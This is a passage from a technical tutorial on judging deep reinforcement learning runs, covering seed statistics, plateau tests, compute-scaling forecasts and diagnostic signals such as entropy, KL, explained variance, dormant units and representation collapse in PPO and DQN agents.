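Smoothing hides short failures and makes real changes appear later than they happened. If the return drops from 90 to 0 for five episodes, a rolling mean over 100 episodes dips only to 85.5. Once smoothed, a run that alternates between 60 and 100 looks the same as one that stays at 80. Plotting the raw points behind the smoothed line avoids both problems.

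Averaging the last few checkpoints can give a better estimate of typical performance than the final one alone, especially for DQN-type agents, whose greedy actions keep changing late in training. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) measured how much one seed's greedy return varied over its last 20 checkpoints. The median standard deviation was between 5.1 and 21.0 points for the DQN agents, depending on the variant and task, and at most 0.6 for the paper's proposed method. The final score of a single DQN run therefore depends a good deal on exactly when training stopped.

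Reward normalisation can flatten a rising return curve. Many implementations divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, so if the returns and their spread both double, the normalised return does not change. The developer should therefore log the raw reward as well. Scaling rewards can also affect learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) multiplied the rewards of a simulated running robot by various constants and found that one algorithm failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01.

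When the curriculum changes during training, the same return can mean different things at different times. In the rocket study, the maximum severity of the weather rose steadily over the first half of each stage, so a flat return during that half could have come from an improving policy. The reward weights also changed between stages. In the second stage, the rocket started within 15 units of the pad and could earn almost nothing by approaching it. In the third, closing a typical starting distance of 1,250 units earned about 10 points, so the rise in return from around zero to 9 or 10 between these stages is mostly due to the change in scoring.

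In language-model training, removing prompts can change the average pass rate even when the model stays the same. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, permanently dropped any prompt that the model had learned to solve at least 90% of the time. If half the prompts have a pass rate of 95% and the other half 45%, dropping the first half lowers the training average from 70% to 45%. Khatri and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring progress on 1,000 prompts that they kept out of training.

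Reporting the best checkpoint's score inflates the result. If 20 checkpoints all have a true return of 80, and evaluation noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 89 on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm called CURL that had appeared to beat an older one, DER, on a set of Atari games, but the CURL results were based on maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it scored far above the published CURL results.

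Picking a checkpoint is legitimate if the developer picks it using one set of episodes and reports its score on another. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) chooses checkpoints on validation maps and tests them on 64 new maps. *MLToolBench* (2026) avoids selection by reporting the final checkpoint of every run.

### Several seeds, and what a summary hides

Suppose five seeds of the same training run end with returns of 90, 88, 91, 35 and 89. The mean is 78.6, which is not close to any run's return. The median is 89. The interquartile mean (IQM) discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With these five scores, it drops the 35 and the 91 and is also 89.

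Neither 89 shows that a run failed. Both figures would be the same if the fourth seed had scored 0 or 87 instead of 35. The median would still be 89 if the seed that scored 88 had failed too. The failure does lower the mean, but five mediocre runs could also average 78.6. The report should therefore list all five returns and state that one run in five failed, because anyone who repeats the recipe once may get a run like the one that scored 35.

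Five seeds are also too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. If one of the five fails, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is about 4% to 62%. If the true failure rate is 20%, all five seeds will succeed about a third of the time. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses 50 seeds, and even when all 50 succeed, the interval for the success rate extends down to 92.9%.

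A bootstrap interval shows how much a summary depends on the particular runs. The analyst draws five returns at random, with replacement, from the five observed, computes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these means, here about 57 to 90. The textbook interval based on the t distribution is wider, from 48 to 109, and its upper end is impossible if the highest possible return is 100. The bootstrap interval can instead be too narrow, as Agarwal and colleagues found with three runs, because it only resamples returns that occurred.

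They recommend pooling information across tasks when a benchmark has many. Their stratified bootstrap resamples the runs separately within each task, so every draw keeps the same mix of tasks, and then computes the summary across all tasks. The scores first need a common scale, and on Atari researchers usually set a random agent's score to 0 and an average human player's to 1.

A performance profile keeps the whole distribution. For each threshold $\tau$, it plots the fraction of runs that scored above it. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs on each,

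$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on task $m$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the five seeds, the profile is at 1 up to a return of 35, stays at 0.8 until 88, and then falls to 0 by 91. The long shelf at 0.8 is the failed seed. The area under the profile is the mean, 78.6, and the profile crosses 0.5 at the median, 89.

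A company that will deploy only one trained model can estimate that model's return better by running more evaluation episodes than by training with more seeds. Other seeds still help it judge a plateau. A run that has flattened at 35 may have stopped improving, but runs with other seeds show that the same training recipe can reach 90.

How many seeds are enough depends on the size of the difference that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\delta$ between two training methods at the usual 5% level, each method needs roughly

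$$n \approx 15.7\,(\sigma/\delta)^2$$

seeds, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, that means 16 seeds for a gap of 5 points and 99 for a gap of 2. Reducing each run to a yes-or-no verdict makes matters worse. *Memory or a Clock?*, which compares agents with and without memory in grid worlds, needs 93 seeds to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of runs that acquire a skill.

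More seeds also cannot make up for too few test levels. In the same comparison, 21 seeds would measure the gap between the two agents to within 5 points on the fixed set of maps. Measuring it that precisely for new maps in general would take 178 seeds, and adding maps is more efficient.

### How researchers came to report seeds

Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times on the simulated running robot, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly ($p = 0.0016$), which would normally suggest two different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every deep RL paper in their review used five seeds or fewer. Some published results also averaged only the best few of several runs.

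Flat learning curves have also misled people. Henderson and colleagues found that an agent in a swimming task could collect a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve looked like successful optimisation, and only videos showed that the agent was not swimming properly.

Four years later, Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with a budget of two to three hours of play per game. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. Medians from small samples of the 100 runs varied widely, and the published ranking of one pair of algorithms was probably backwards. A reliable median needed 50 to 100 runs, and the IQM needed far fewer. Later papers have adopted their recommendations. *CIG* (2026), a paper on exploration, uses five seeds and reports the IQM with stratified bootstrap intervals, which it describes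 as the accepted practice. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe RL, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that adding seeds narrowed the intervals a lot up to five seeds and only a little after that, so they used ten, each with 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy.

Research on language models is well behind this. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) audited 42 papers on RL for language models and found evidence of repeated training runs in one of 15 papers on reasoning and nine of 27 on agents and related topics. The obvious reason is that training a language model several times is expensive.

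Some evidence suggests that these runs vary less. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) repeated GRPO training with three seeds and got average scores of 50.2, 50.2 and 49.5 over six maths benchmarks, although scores on the 30-question AIME 2024 ranged from 24.2 to 26.5. In *MLToolBench*, three runs ended at 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8%. All three started from the same fine-tuned model, whereas a classic RL agent starts from random weights, which probably explains part of the difference. Agreement among three seeds cannot rule out an occasional failure, though. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement methods, describes a case where the third seed changed the finding. It recommends using at least three seeds and a control that goes through the same evaluation without any training. One statistic currently used to measure newly gained abilities gave such an untrained control a rate of 0.28.

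### Testing the slope and extending the run

To judge whether a return curve is flat, the developer needs a window, such as the last fifth of training, and a tolerance, which is the smallest rate of improvement that would matter. Choosing them after seeing the curve makes the test unreliable, because almost any noisy curve has a flat stretch somewhere.

The developer then fits a straight line to each seed's evaluation returns inside the window. Suppose the tolerance is 1 point per million steps, and five seeds have slopes of 0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1. The average is 0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.6. The whole interval lies within the tolerance, so by this definition the average return has settled. An interval that only contains zero would not be enough, because an interval from −3 to 4 does too, yet it allows a gain of 4 points per million steps.

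Taking one slope per seed avoids the common mistake of treating points from the same run as independent. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, and neighbouring points on a smoothed curve share most of their data, so assuming they are independent makes the interval too narrow. The individual slopes are also worth checking, because a rising run and a falling one can average to zero.

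Extending the run reveals gains that are too slow to detect within the window. A slope of 0.5 points per million steps passes the test above, yet it adds 10 points over 20 million steps. The extension should not use a learning rate that has already decayed to almost nothing, because tiny updates flatten the curve even if there is more to learn. In the rocket study, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its initial value over each stage. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint at a higher rate would show whether the schedule had caused the plateau.

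More training can also make the policy worse. For example, the baseline recipe of Khatri and colleagues became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Even extending a run for as long as is practical can't rule out a later rise in the return, because some plateaus end in a sudden jump and others last only until the training data provide a learning signal.

### Forecasting the ceiling

When an extension would cost tens of thousands of GPU-hours, developers would rather predict its result. Khatri and colleagues fit a saturating curve to the pass rate on held-out maths problems:

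$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the computing time spent on RL, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ describe efficiency. They can make a recipe look better early on even if it ends lower because its $A$ is smaller.

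For one run of the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, the fit gave $A = 0.61$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. By the formula, the model had made 90% of its possible gain after 8,000 GPU-hours and would reach 97% after 16,000. A developer can use such numbers to decide whether the remaining gain is worth paying for. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, and Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

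The largest test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Using data from the first 50,000 hours, minus an irregular early phase, the fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the pass rate did level off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data. The accurate forecast is somewhat less impressive than a doubling of compute suggests, because the fitted parameters imply that the model had already made 93% of its gain by the halfway point. The forecast therefore concerned mainly the last few per cent. The forecasts held for stable recipes, but several of the recipes the group tried were unstable at that scale.

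A saturating curve can fit the data well without proving that performance has a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most projects. Data that end before the curve bends cannot show whether performance will level off. The paper compares the saturating curve with a simpler law in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute and never levels off. Both explained more than 99% of the variance on average in the range used for fitting. Predictions up to twice the compute used for fitting were reliable in maths and less so in coding and planning.

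The formula describes one smooth rise towards one ceiling, so it cannot forecast a late jump. Suppose a model follows the fitted curve above for 12,000 GPU-hours and then discovers a better method that lifts its pass rate to 0.70. The data from the first 8,000 hours would be the same with or without the discovery, so the fit would still predict 0.61. The small error margin does not account for such a jump, because it comes from repeated runs in which none happened.

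## Reading the signals of the policy, the value function and the network

A flat return can mean that an agent has mastered its task or that it can no longer learn. Training libraries log about a dozen other quantities at every update, and some of them help to distinguish these cases. These quantities take little extra compute because they come from the batch the agent is already training on, but this also means they don't show how the policy or value function changes for states outside the batch. Most of them also don't show damage inside the network.

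### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's action probabilities are in a state:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln \pi(a|s)$$

A policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of $0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325$ nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An even split gives the maximum, $\ln 2 = 0.693$, and a certain choice gives 0. Entropy normally starts near the maximum and declines as the policy comes to favour some actions over others. A steep fall before the return has risen much is a warning sign, because the agent stops trying actions that might be better. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used RL library, logs entropy with its sign reversed, so its "entropy loss" rises towards zero as entropy falls.

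Policies for continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, usually draw from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The entropy per action dimension is then $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which is 1.42 nats for $\sigma = 1$ and −0.88 for $\sigma = 0.1$. Because this entropy can be negative, a value of zero has no special meaning.

The logged entropy is an average over states, so very different policies can have the same value. An average of 0.325 could come from a policy that splits 0.9/0.1 between two actions in every state, or from one that is certain in 53% of states and chooses at random in the other 47%. Entropy also doesn't depend on which action the policy prefers, so swapping the 0.9 and the 0.1 leaves it unchanged but may turn a good policy into a bad one.

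### KL divergence and clip fraction

The KL divergence measures how far an update has moved the policy. With $\rho$ for PPO's ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, it is

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}[-\ln \rho].$$

Suppose an update changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, so the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The first action contributes $-\ln 1.2 = -0.182$ and the second $-\ln 0.8 = 0.223$, and the average is 0.020. Each sample is about ten times as large in magnitude as the average, so an estimate from a few samples is very noisy and can be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* describes the same problem in language models.

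Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, shows how to reduce the noise without introducing a bias. CleanRL's *Proximal Policy Gradient (PPO)*, the manual page of another popular implementation, recommends logging

$$(\rho - 1) - \ln \rho.$$

The ratio averages 1 over actions drawn from the old policy, so the extra term $\rho - 1$ averages 0. At $\rho = 1.2$ the estimate is $0.2 - 0.182 = 0.018$, and at $\rho = 0.8$ it is 0.023. Their average is still 0.020, but each sample is now close to it and none can be negative.

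OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* describes an implementation that uses this approximate KL to decide when to stop reusing a batch early, with a default target of 0.01. In a healthy run, the values stay around such a target and shrink as the policy settles. If they stay several times higher, the policy has moved so far that the advantages estimated for the old one may no longer apply. A value near zero can mean that the policy has converged, that the advantages are all close to zero, or that the learning rate has decayed to almost nothing. The measure also covers only one update at a time. Many small updates can add up to a large drift, so language-model developers also log the KL divergence to a fixed reference model.

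The clip fraction is the share of samples whose ratio $\rho$ lies outside PPO's limits, $|\rho - 1| > \epsilon$. The online course walkinglabs gives 5% to 15% as the normal range and treats a sustained value above 30% as a sign that the policy is changing too aggressively. These thresholds depend on $\epsilon$ and on how often each batch is reused. Every sample outside the limits counts equally, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ a ratio of 1.21 counts the same as a ratio of 5. The usual count also includes samples that clipping does not affect. For example, if an action has a positive advantage but its probability has dropped to 0.7 times the old value, the ratio is outside the limits, but the objective still pushes the probability back up.

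Clipping is only part of what keeps each policy close to the previous one. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) found that small code-level choices often determine how far the policy can move, even with the same objective. Those choices also accounted for most of PPO's advantage over its predecessor, TRPO, which limits the KL divergence explicitly. The same clip fraction can therefore accompany quite different policy changes in two codebases.

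### Explained variance and value loss

Explained variance compares the critic's errors with the spread of the returns:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

For returns of 1, 2, 3, 4 and predictions of 2, 2, 3, 3, the errors are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their variance is 0.5 and that of the returns is 1.25, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.5/1.25 = 0.6. A perfect critic scores 1, a critic that predicts the same number everywhere scores 0, and a critic with a negative score does worse than a constant prediction. The curve usually starts near 0 and rises as the critic learns. If it stays near 0, the critic does little to reduce the noise in the advantages.

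Adding 10 to all four predictions raises the mean squared error from 0.5 to 100.5 but leaves the score at 0.6, because adding a constant to the errors does not change their variance. The score can also fall when nothing has gone wrong. If the agent starts doing well in every episode and the variance of its returns drops from 1.25 to 0.5, the critic's score falls from 0.6 to 0 even if its errors stay the same.

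The value loss is the average squared difference between the critic's prediction and its target. The target can be the observed return or a bootstrapped estimate, and in the simplest bootstrapped case the difference is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The loss often rises when the agent first finds rewards and falls later. No loss value is good in general, since doubling all rewards quadruples the loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* advises watching for spikes and NaN values. Ordinary noise is less worrying. *How to inspect your deep Q-learning?*, a tutorial on a small grid world, shows a noisy loss in a run whose policy solves the task. One reason it gives is that all the Q-values can shift by the same amount, which changes the loss but not the greedy action.

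A small TD error does not imply accurate values. If the critic overestimates every state by $c$, the TD error changes by only $\gamma c - c = -(1-\gamma)c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 10 shifts it by 0.1. The error shifts by the full 10 only at the last step of an episode, where the target includes no further prediction.

*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) derives a general version. It splits the critic's error into patterns over the states, each with a number $\lambda$ that is close to 1 if the pattern changes little from one state to the next. In the squared TD error, each pattern has weight $(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant error ($\lambda = 1$) has a weight of 0.0001, while an error that flips its sign at every step ($\lambda = -1$) has a weight of 3.96, about 40,000 times as much. TD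 learning therefore removes jagged errors first, and the loss can look settled while a large smooth error remains.

### Overestimated Q-values

Q-learning tends to overestimate action values because its target takes the maximum over noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. Bootstrapping then passes this error on to earlier states.

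The simplest check is to compare the predicted value of the starting state with the discounted return that the greedy policy actually gets from there. An upper limit on the return provides another check. If the reward per step is at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no true value exceeds $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, so an average Q-value of 300 must be wrong. In the grid world of *How to inspect your deep Q-learning?*, the only reward is 1 for reaching the target, and the Q-values level off near 1, as expected. Even if the prediction and the return agree at the starting state, the agent may still rank actions incorrectly elsewhere. An overestimate that is equal for all actions does not change the policy.

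### Gradient norm and episode length

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, $\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. Isolated spikes can precede a damaging update, and a norm near zero means the current batch gives the network almost nothing to learn from. Slow trends are harder to interpret, partly because the gradient of a Gaussian policy depends on its standard deviation $\sigma$. The gradient of the policy's log-probability with respect to its mean action $\mu$ is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, and sampled actions typically lie about $\sigma$ from the mean, so the gradient's typical size is $1/\sigma$, which doubles when $\sigma$ halves.

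In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) prove bounds of this kind for PPO and show that the sharpness, the largest curvature of the objective, grows like $1/\sigma^2$. To test both results, they trained a simulated robot arm with 30 seeds and reset $\sigma$ to its starting value every 500 iterations. The gradient norm grew as $1/\sigma$ raised to a power slightly above 1, and the sharpness as $1/\sigma$ raised to a power of about 2. A rising gradient norm can therefore reflect only shrinking exploration.

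A falling gradient norm can also be a bad sign. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that in large dense networks, gradient norms collapsed late in training while more and more of the critic's units became inactive. Networks with most of their connections removed largely avoided this.

What episode length means depends on the task. Longer episodes are good if the agent has to balance a pole but bad if it has to leave a maze. Length can also distort other curves. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the documentation of a training framework, warns that the framework divides its logged step reward by the episode length. If success earns a reward of 1, a robot that succeeds in 50 steps scores 0.02, while one that succeeds in 100 steps scores 0.01. The documentation recommends reading the success rate instead.

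### Testing PPO's gradients and value estimates

These curves are harder to trust because PPO doesn't work the way its theory describes. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested PPO and TRPO on simulated walking and hopping robots. The algorithms estimated each gradient from about 2,000 steps of experience. For the hardest task, a humanoid, they approximated the true gradient using ten million steps and measured the angle between it and the ordinary estimates. The estimates matched the true gradient poorly, especially later in training and on harder tasks, and in some cases the correlation was zero or negative. The agents still kept improving, presumably because many weakly informative updates add up.

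A developer can run a cheaper version of this test by computing two gradients from independent batches under the same policy. If each is the true gradient $g$ plus independent noise whose expected squared length is $n^2$, the cosine of the angle between them is roughly

$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + n^2}.$$

A cosine of 0.1 means that about 90% of the squared gradient norm is noise. The gradient-norm curve then mostly tracks the noise, so the developer can infer little from a steady norm about how close the policy is to a stationary point.

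Ilyas and colleagues tested the critic for a simulated two-legged walker on new data. Its relative error was small when measured against its training target, which is the old prediction plus the estimated advantage, but about 50% when measured against the actual returns. Explained variance can therefore overstate how well a critic predicts returns if an implementation computes it from such targets. The critic was still useful, since agents trained without any baseline collected little more than a tenth as much reward.

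The third test concerned the surrogate, the quantity that PPO maximises on each batch in place of the return. Early in training, policies that scored higher on it also earned more reward. Later, a step in PPO's update direction often raised the surrogate but lowered the true reward, even when the group estimated both from far more data than usual. A rising surrogate is therefore no evidence of progress. Similarly, according to the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, the value of its policy-gradient loss "does not have much meaning".

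These experiments used networks with two layers of 64 units. Batches have since grown much larger. The robot-arm runs of Grieco and colleagues collected 98,304 steps per iteration, 48 times as many as these experiments. Larger batches make gradients less noisy, so the exact figures from 2018 are not a reliable guide to a current run. In PPO, the mismatch between the surrogate objective and the reward persisted with more data, so a larger batch alone is unlikely to remove it.

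### Diagnosing a run from combined signals

An example log in the Stable-Baselines3 manual illustrates how to read these signals together. After 77,824 steps, a PPO agent had an explained variance of 0.999, an approximate KL of 0.038 and a clip fraction of 24%. The critic's fit looks excellent, but the policy is still changing quickly, with a KL nearly four times the target in OpenAI's implementation. This policy has not converged, whatever the return curve looks like. The average episode length was 200 in both training and evaluation, probably because of a time limit, so it doesn't help determine whether training has settled.

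A harder case is three hypothetical PPO runs in a set of mazes. The agent has four possible moves, receives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and has at most 200 steps per episode. In all three runs, the success rate has been flat for the last hundred updates.

| Signal | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 12% | 96% | 3%, after a peak of 90% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.38 |
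| Approximate KL | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Clip fraction | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Explained variance | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Mean episode length | 178 | 37 | 197 |

The policy in run A became nearly deterministic too early. An entropy of 0.03 means that the favourite move has a probability of about 99.6%, so the agent departs from it less than once per 200-step episode on average. It takes about 20 steps to solve the mazes where its preferred moves work, and runs out of time in the rest. Because it hardly ever tries anything else, the advantages are close to zero and the policy stays the same. The explained variance is high because the critic has learned which mazes this poor policy can solve, so it is not evidence that the policy is good.

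Run B has the same entropy, KL and clip fraction, but it has learned the task, so the policy's signals alone cannot distinguish the two runs. Its critic scores worse because the few remaining failures are hard to predict and the returns otherwise hardly vary.

To test the diagnosis of run A, the developer can resume training from a checkpoint saved before the entropy fell, with a larger entropy bonus or a lower learning rate. If the success rate then climbs well past 12%, the plateau was premature. If it doesn't, something else is limiting the agent, such as an observation that leaves out the exit.

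The agent in Run C once solved 90% of the mazes, so it should not be choosing actions at random, yet its entropy is almost the highest possible. Entropy that high normally suggests that an agent is still exploring, but the tiny KL shows that this one isn't relearning how to solve the mazes. It is also useful to measure how much the action probabilities differ between states. If they are the same everywhere, the network no longer distinguishes one state from another.

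### Dormant units

A network can lose part of its capacity when units (its artificial neurons) stop responding to inputs. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by its average absolute activation $|h_i|$ divided by the mean for its layer:

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k|}$$

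Here $H$ is the number of units in the layer, and a unit is $\tau$-dormant if $s_i \le \tau$. If a layer's four units have average activations of 4, 3, 0.98 and 0.02, the layer mean is 2 and the last unit's score is 0.01. With $\tau = 0.025$, a quarter of the layer is dormant.

The share of dormant units rose steadily while DQN agents learned Atari games. Most units that became dormant stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect performance. To find the cause, researchers trained an image classifier. The number of dormant units fell when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time the researchers shuffled the labels during training. The number also grew in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, and fell when the learning targets were fixed too. The moving targets of Q-learning therefore seem to be the main cause, more than the changing data.

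More updates per step of experience produced more dormant units and lower scores. On 17 games, standard DQN collapsed when given eight times its usual number of updates, but periodically resetting the dormant units prevented the collapse.

*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that in newer networks this measure is a poor guide to whether a unit is still learning. Normalisation layers rescale activations, side branches mix the outputs of several units, and some activation functions let a unit learn while its output is near zero. The paper replaces the activation in the score with the size of the gradient reaching the unit. In a modern network learning to make a simulated dog walk, resets based on activations missed many units that had stopped learning and erased others that were learning well.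 On the older, simpler networks, both criteria worked about equally well, so the 2023 findings still hold for the agents they came from.

Other recent results also indicate that a low count of dormant units is weak evidence that a network is healthy. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) replaced the dormancy criterion in two existing reset methods for teams of agents with a new criterion, and both methods improved. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) tracked several symptoms of declining learning ability across sequences of tasks and found almost no dormant units in two of its environments.

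### Falling rank and the collapse of PPO

Units can all be active and still carry the same information, and the rank of the representation measures this redundancy. The developer records the activations of the last hidden layer (the features) for many states and arranges them in a matrix. The matrix's singular values give the strength of each independent direction. The approximate rank is the smallest number of directions that accounts for more than 99% of the total squared strength. For singular values of 10, 3, 1 and 0.5, the squares add up to 110.25. The top two directions cover 98.9% of this total and the top three cover 99.8%, so the rank is 3.

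In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) applied this to PPO with five seeds per setting. The policy network's rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight robot-control settings (four tasks, each with two activation functions). The return eventually collapsed in three of the six games and three of the four robot tasks. Reusing each batch more often made the rank decline earlier.

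The collapsed agents looked like run C. Their entropy was high, but every state produced the same near-uniform action probabilities, because nearly all the features were dead and only a constant term reached the output. In the game Phoenix, the critic's rank was still high when the policy failed, so watching the critic would not have given a warning. The inputs to the activation function of the policy network's last hidden layer grew steadily in every task, which was an earlier sign. The size of the features can stay stable during this growth because dying units offset it.

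PPO's clipping is meant to prevent such large changes, but it limits the change in each state separately. Suppose only one feature is left, with the value 1 in state $x$ and 2 in state $y$, and the policy gives two actions a probability of 0.5 each in both states. An update on $x$ raises the first action's probability there to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, where clipping stops it. The same weights determine the action's probability in $y$, which is now 0.69, a ratio of 1.38. Moalla and colleagues observed the corresponding pattern in their runs, where the ratios below the lower limit fell far below it around the collapse. After the collapse, the policy hardly changed and the ratios returned to normal, so a clip fraction measured then looks reassuring.

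Interventions support the view that the representation helps cause the collapse. When large changes in the inputs to the hidden units were penalised, the rank rose and the return no longer collapsed in two games where it had collapsed before. The networks were small and had no normalisation layers, so collapse may be much more or less common in current designs.

Rank also depends on which states go into the matrix. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* used a related rank based on gradients. In a grid world, this rank rose and fell as the room size changed, for every method, because a random walk produces fewer distinct views in the larger room. Developers comparing checkpoints should therefore compute the rank on one fixed set of states.

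### Interference and changes outside the batch

Interference is the effect that an update on one state has on the predictions for another. If the gradients of the value at states $x$ and $y$ are $g_x$ and $g_y$, an update on $x$ with TD error $\delta$ and learning rate $\eta$ changes the value at $y$ by approximately

$$\Delta V(y) \approx \eta\,\delta\; g_x\cdot g_y.$$

With $\eta\delta = 0.1$, $g_x = (1, 0)$ and $g_y = (0.8, 0.6)$, the value at $x$ rises by 0.1 and the value at $y$ by 0.08. With $g_y = (0, 1)$, the value at $y$ does not change.

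Some interference is necessary, because an agent that learns nothing about $y$ from $x$ cannot generalise. Lyle and colleagues found that networks trained on TD errors had weak interference and behaved rather like lookup tables. They link this to the poor performance of value-based agents in new environments. In networks trained with policy gradients, each update changed the outputs in other states a lot. Too much interference causes problems like the one in the one-feature example. The return on the training levels may not reveal either problem.

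*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* turns this into a quantity that a developer can log. After an update from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, it compares the network's outputs $f$ on a reference batch that was not used in the update:

$$C = \frac{1}{|B_{\text{ref}}|}\sum_{\bar x \in B_{\text{ref}}} d\big(f_{\theta'}(\bar x),\, f_\theta(\bar x)\big)$$

The distance $d$ can be the KL divergence for a policy or the absolute difference for a value. The ordinary KL curve does not include the changes caused by updates on other states, and these changes compound. If an action's probability ratio is 1.15 after its own update, and later updates on other states raise its probability by another 15%, the ratio reaches 1.32 and passes the limit of 1.2 without any clipping.

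The paper also adds a penalty on this churn to PPO and compares the returns with and without it. With networks four times the usual width and six seeds, the penalty raised the final return after ten million steps from about 3,010 to 4,920 for a four-legged robot and from 3,000 to 4,830 for a humanoid. Uncontrolled churn was evidently lowering these agents' returns considerably, which a return curve alone would not have shown.

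However, high churn early in training may help exploration. Schaul and colleagues found that DQN agents often learned Atari games well without random actions, because the constantly changing greedy policy already made them try different things. When the researchers removed random actions and also had the agents act with a rarely updated copy of the network, performance collapsed in most games. Churn is more of a concern late in training, when the developer has to pick one checkpoint.

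### Loss of plasticity

A network loses plasticity when earlier training reduces its ability to learn something new. On a return curve, this can't be distinguished from an agent that has finished learning its task. Developers can measure the loss directly, as capacity loss, by copying a checkpoint, training the copy for a fixed number of updates to imitate a randomly initialised network, and recording the remaining error. In the study by Moalla and colleagues, this error grew during training for both policy and critic, and the policy's error rose sharply around the time the rank collapsed. Sokar and colleagues ran a similar test with a successful agent as the target. They trained both a fresh network and a DQN agent with many dormant units to imitate it. The fresh network improved throughout, while the DQN agent got worse.

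Researchers first studied the problem mainly in value-based agents, but it also affects PPO. *PRIME* (2026) cites a study by Juliani and Ash in which several remedies developed for off-policy methods failed to carry over.

The cause of plasticity loss is still disputed. *SingularClip* (2026) describes three mechanisms: dormant units, gradients from earlier tasks that conflict with the current one, and growing weights. In networks whose output doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, doubling the weights halves the gradients, so learning slows even at a constant learning rate. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) argues that most existing remedies modify the network without explaining why plasticity disappears.

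Grieco and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for PPO with Gaussian policies: $\sigma$ has become too small. They tested this with 100 seeds on a standard task in which a four-legged robot walks on ground whose friction changes every two million steps. Ordinary PPO collapsed after about four million steps, and $\sigma$ collapsed with it. The remedies that worked, such as penalising large weights, also kept $\sigma$ higher. When the group ran PPO without the weight penalty but forced $\sigma$ to follow the values from a run with it, the rewards were about the same as in that run.

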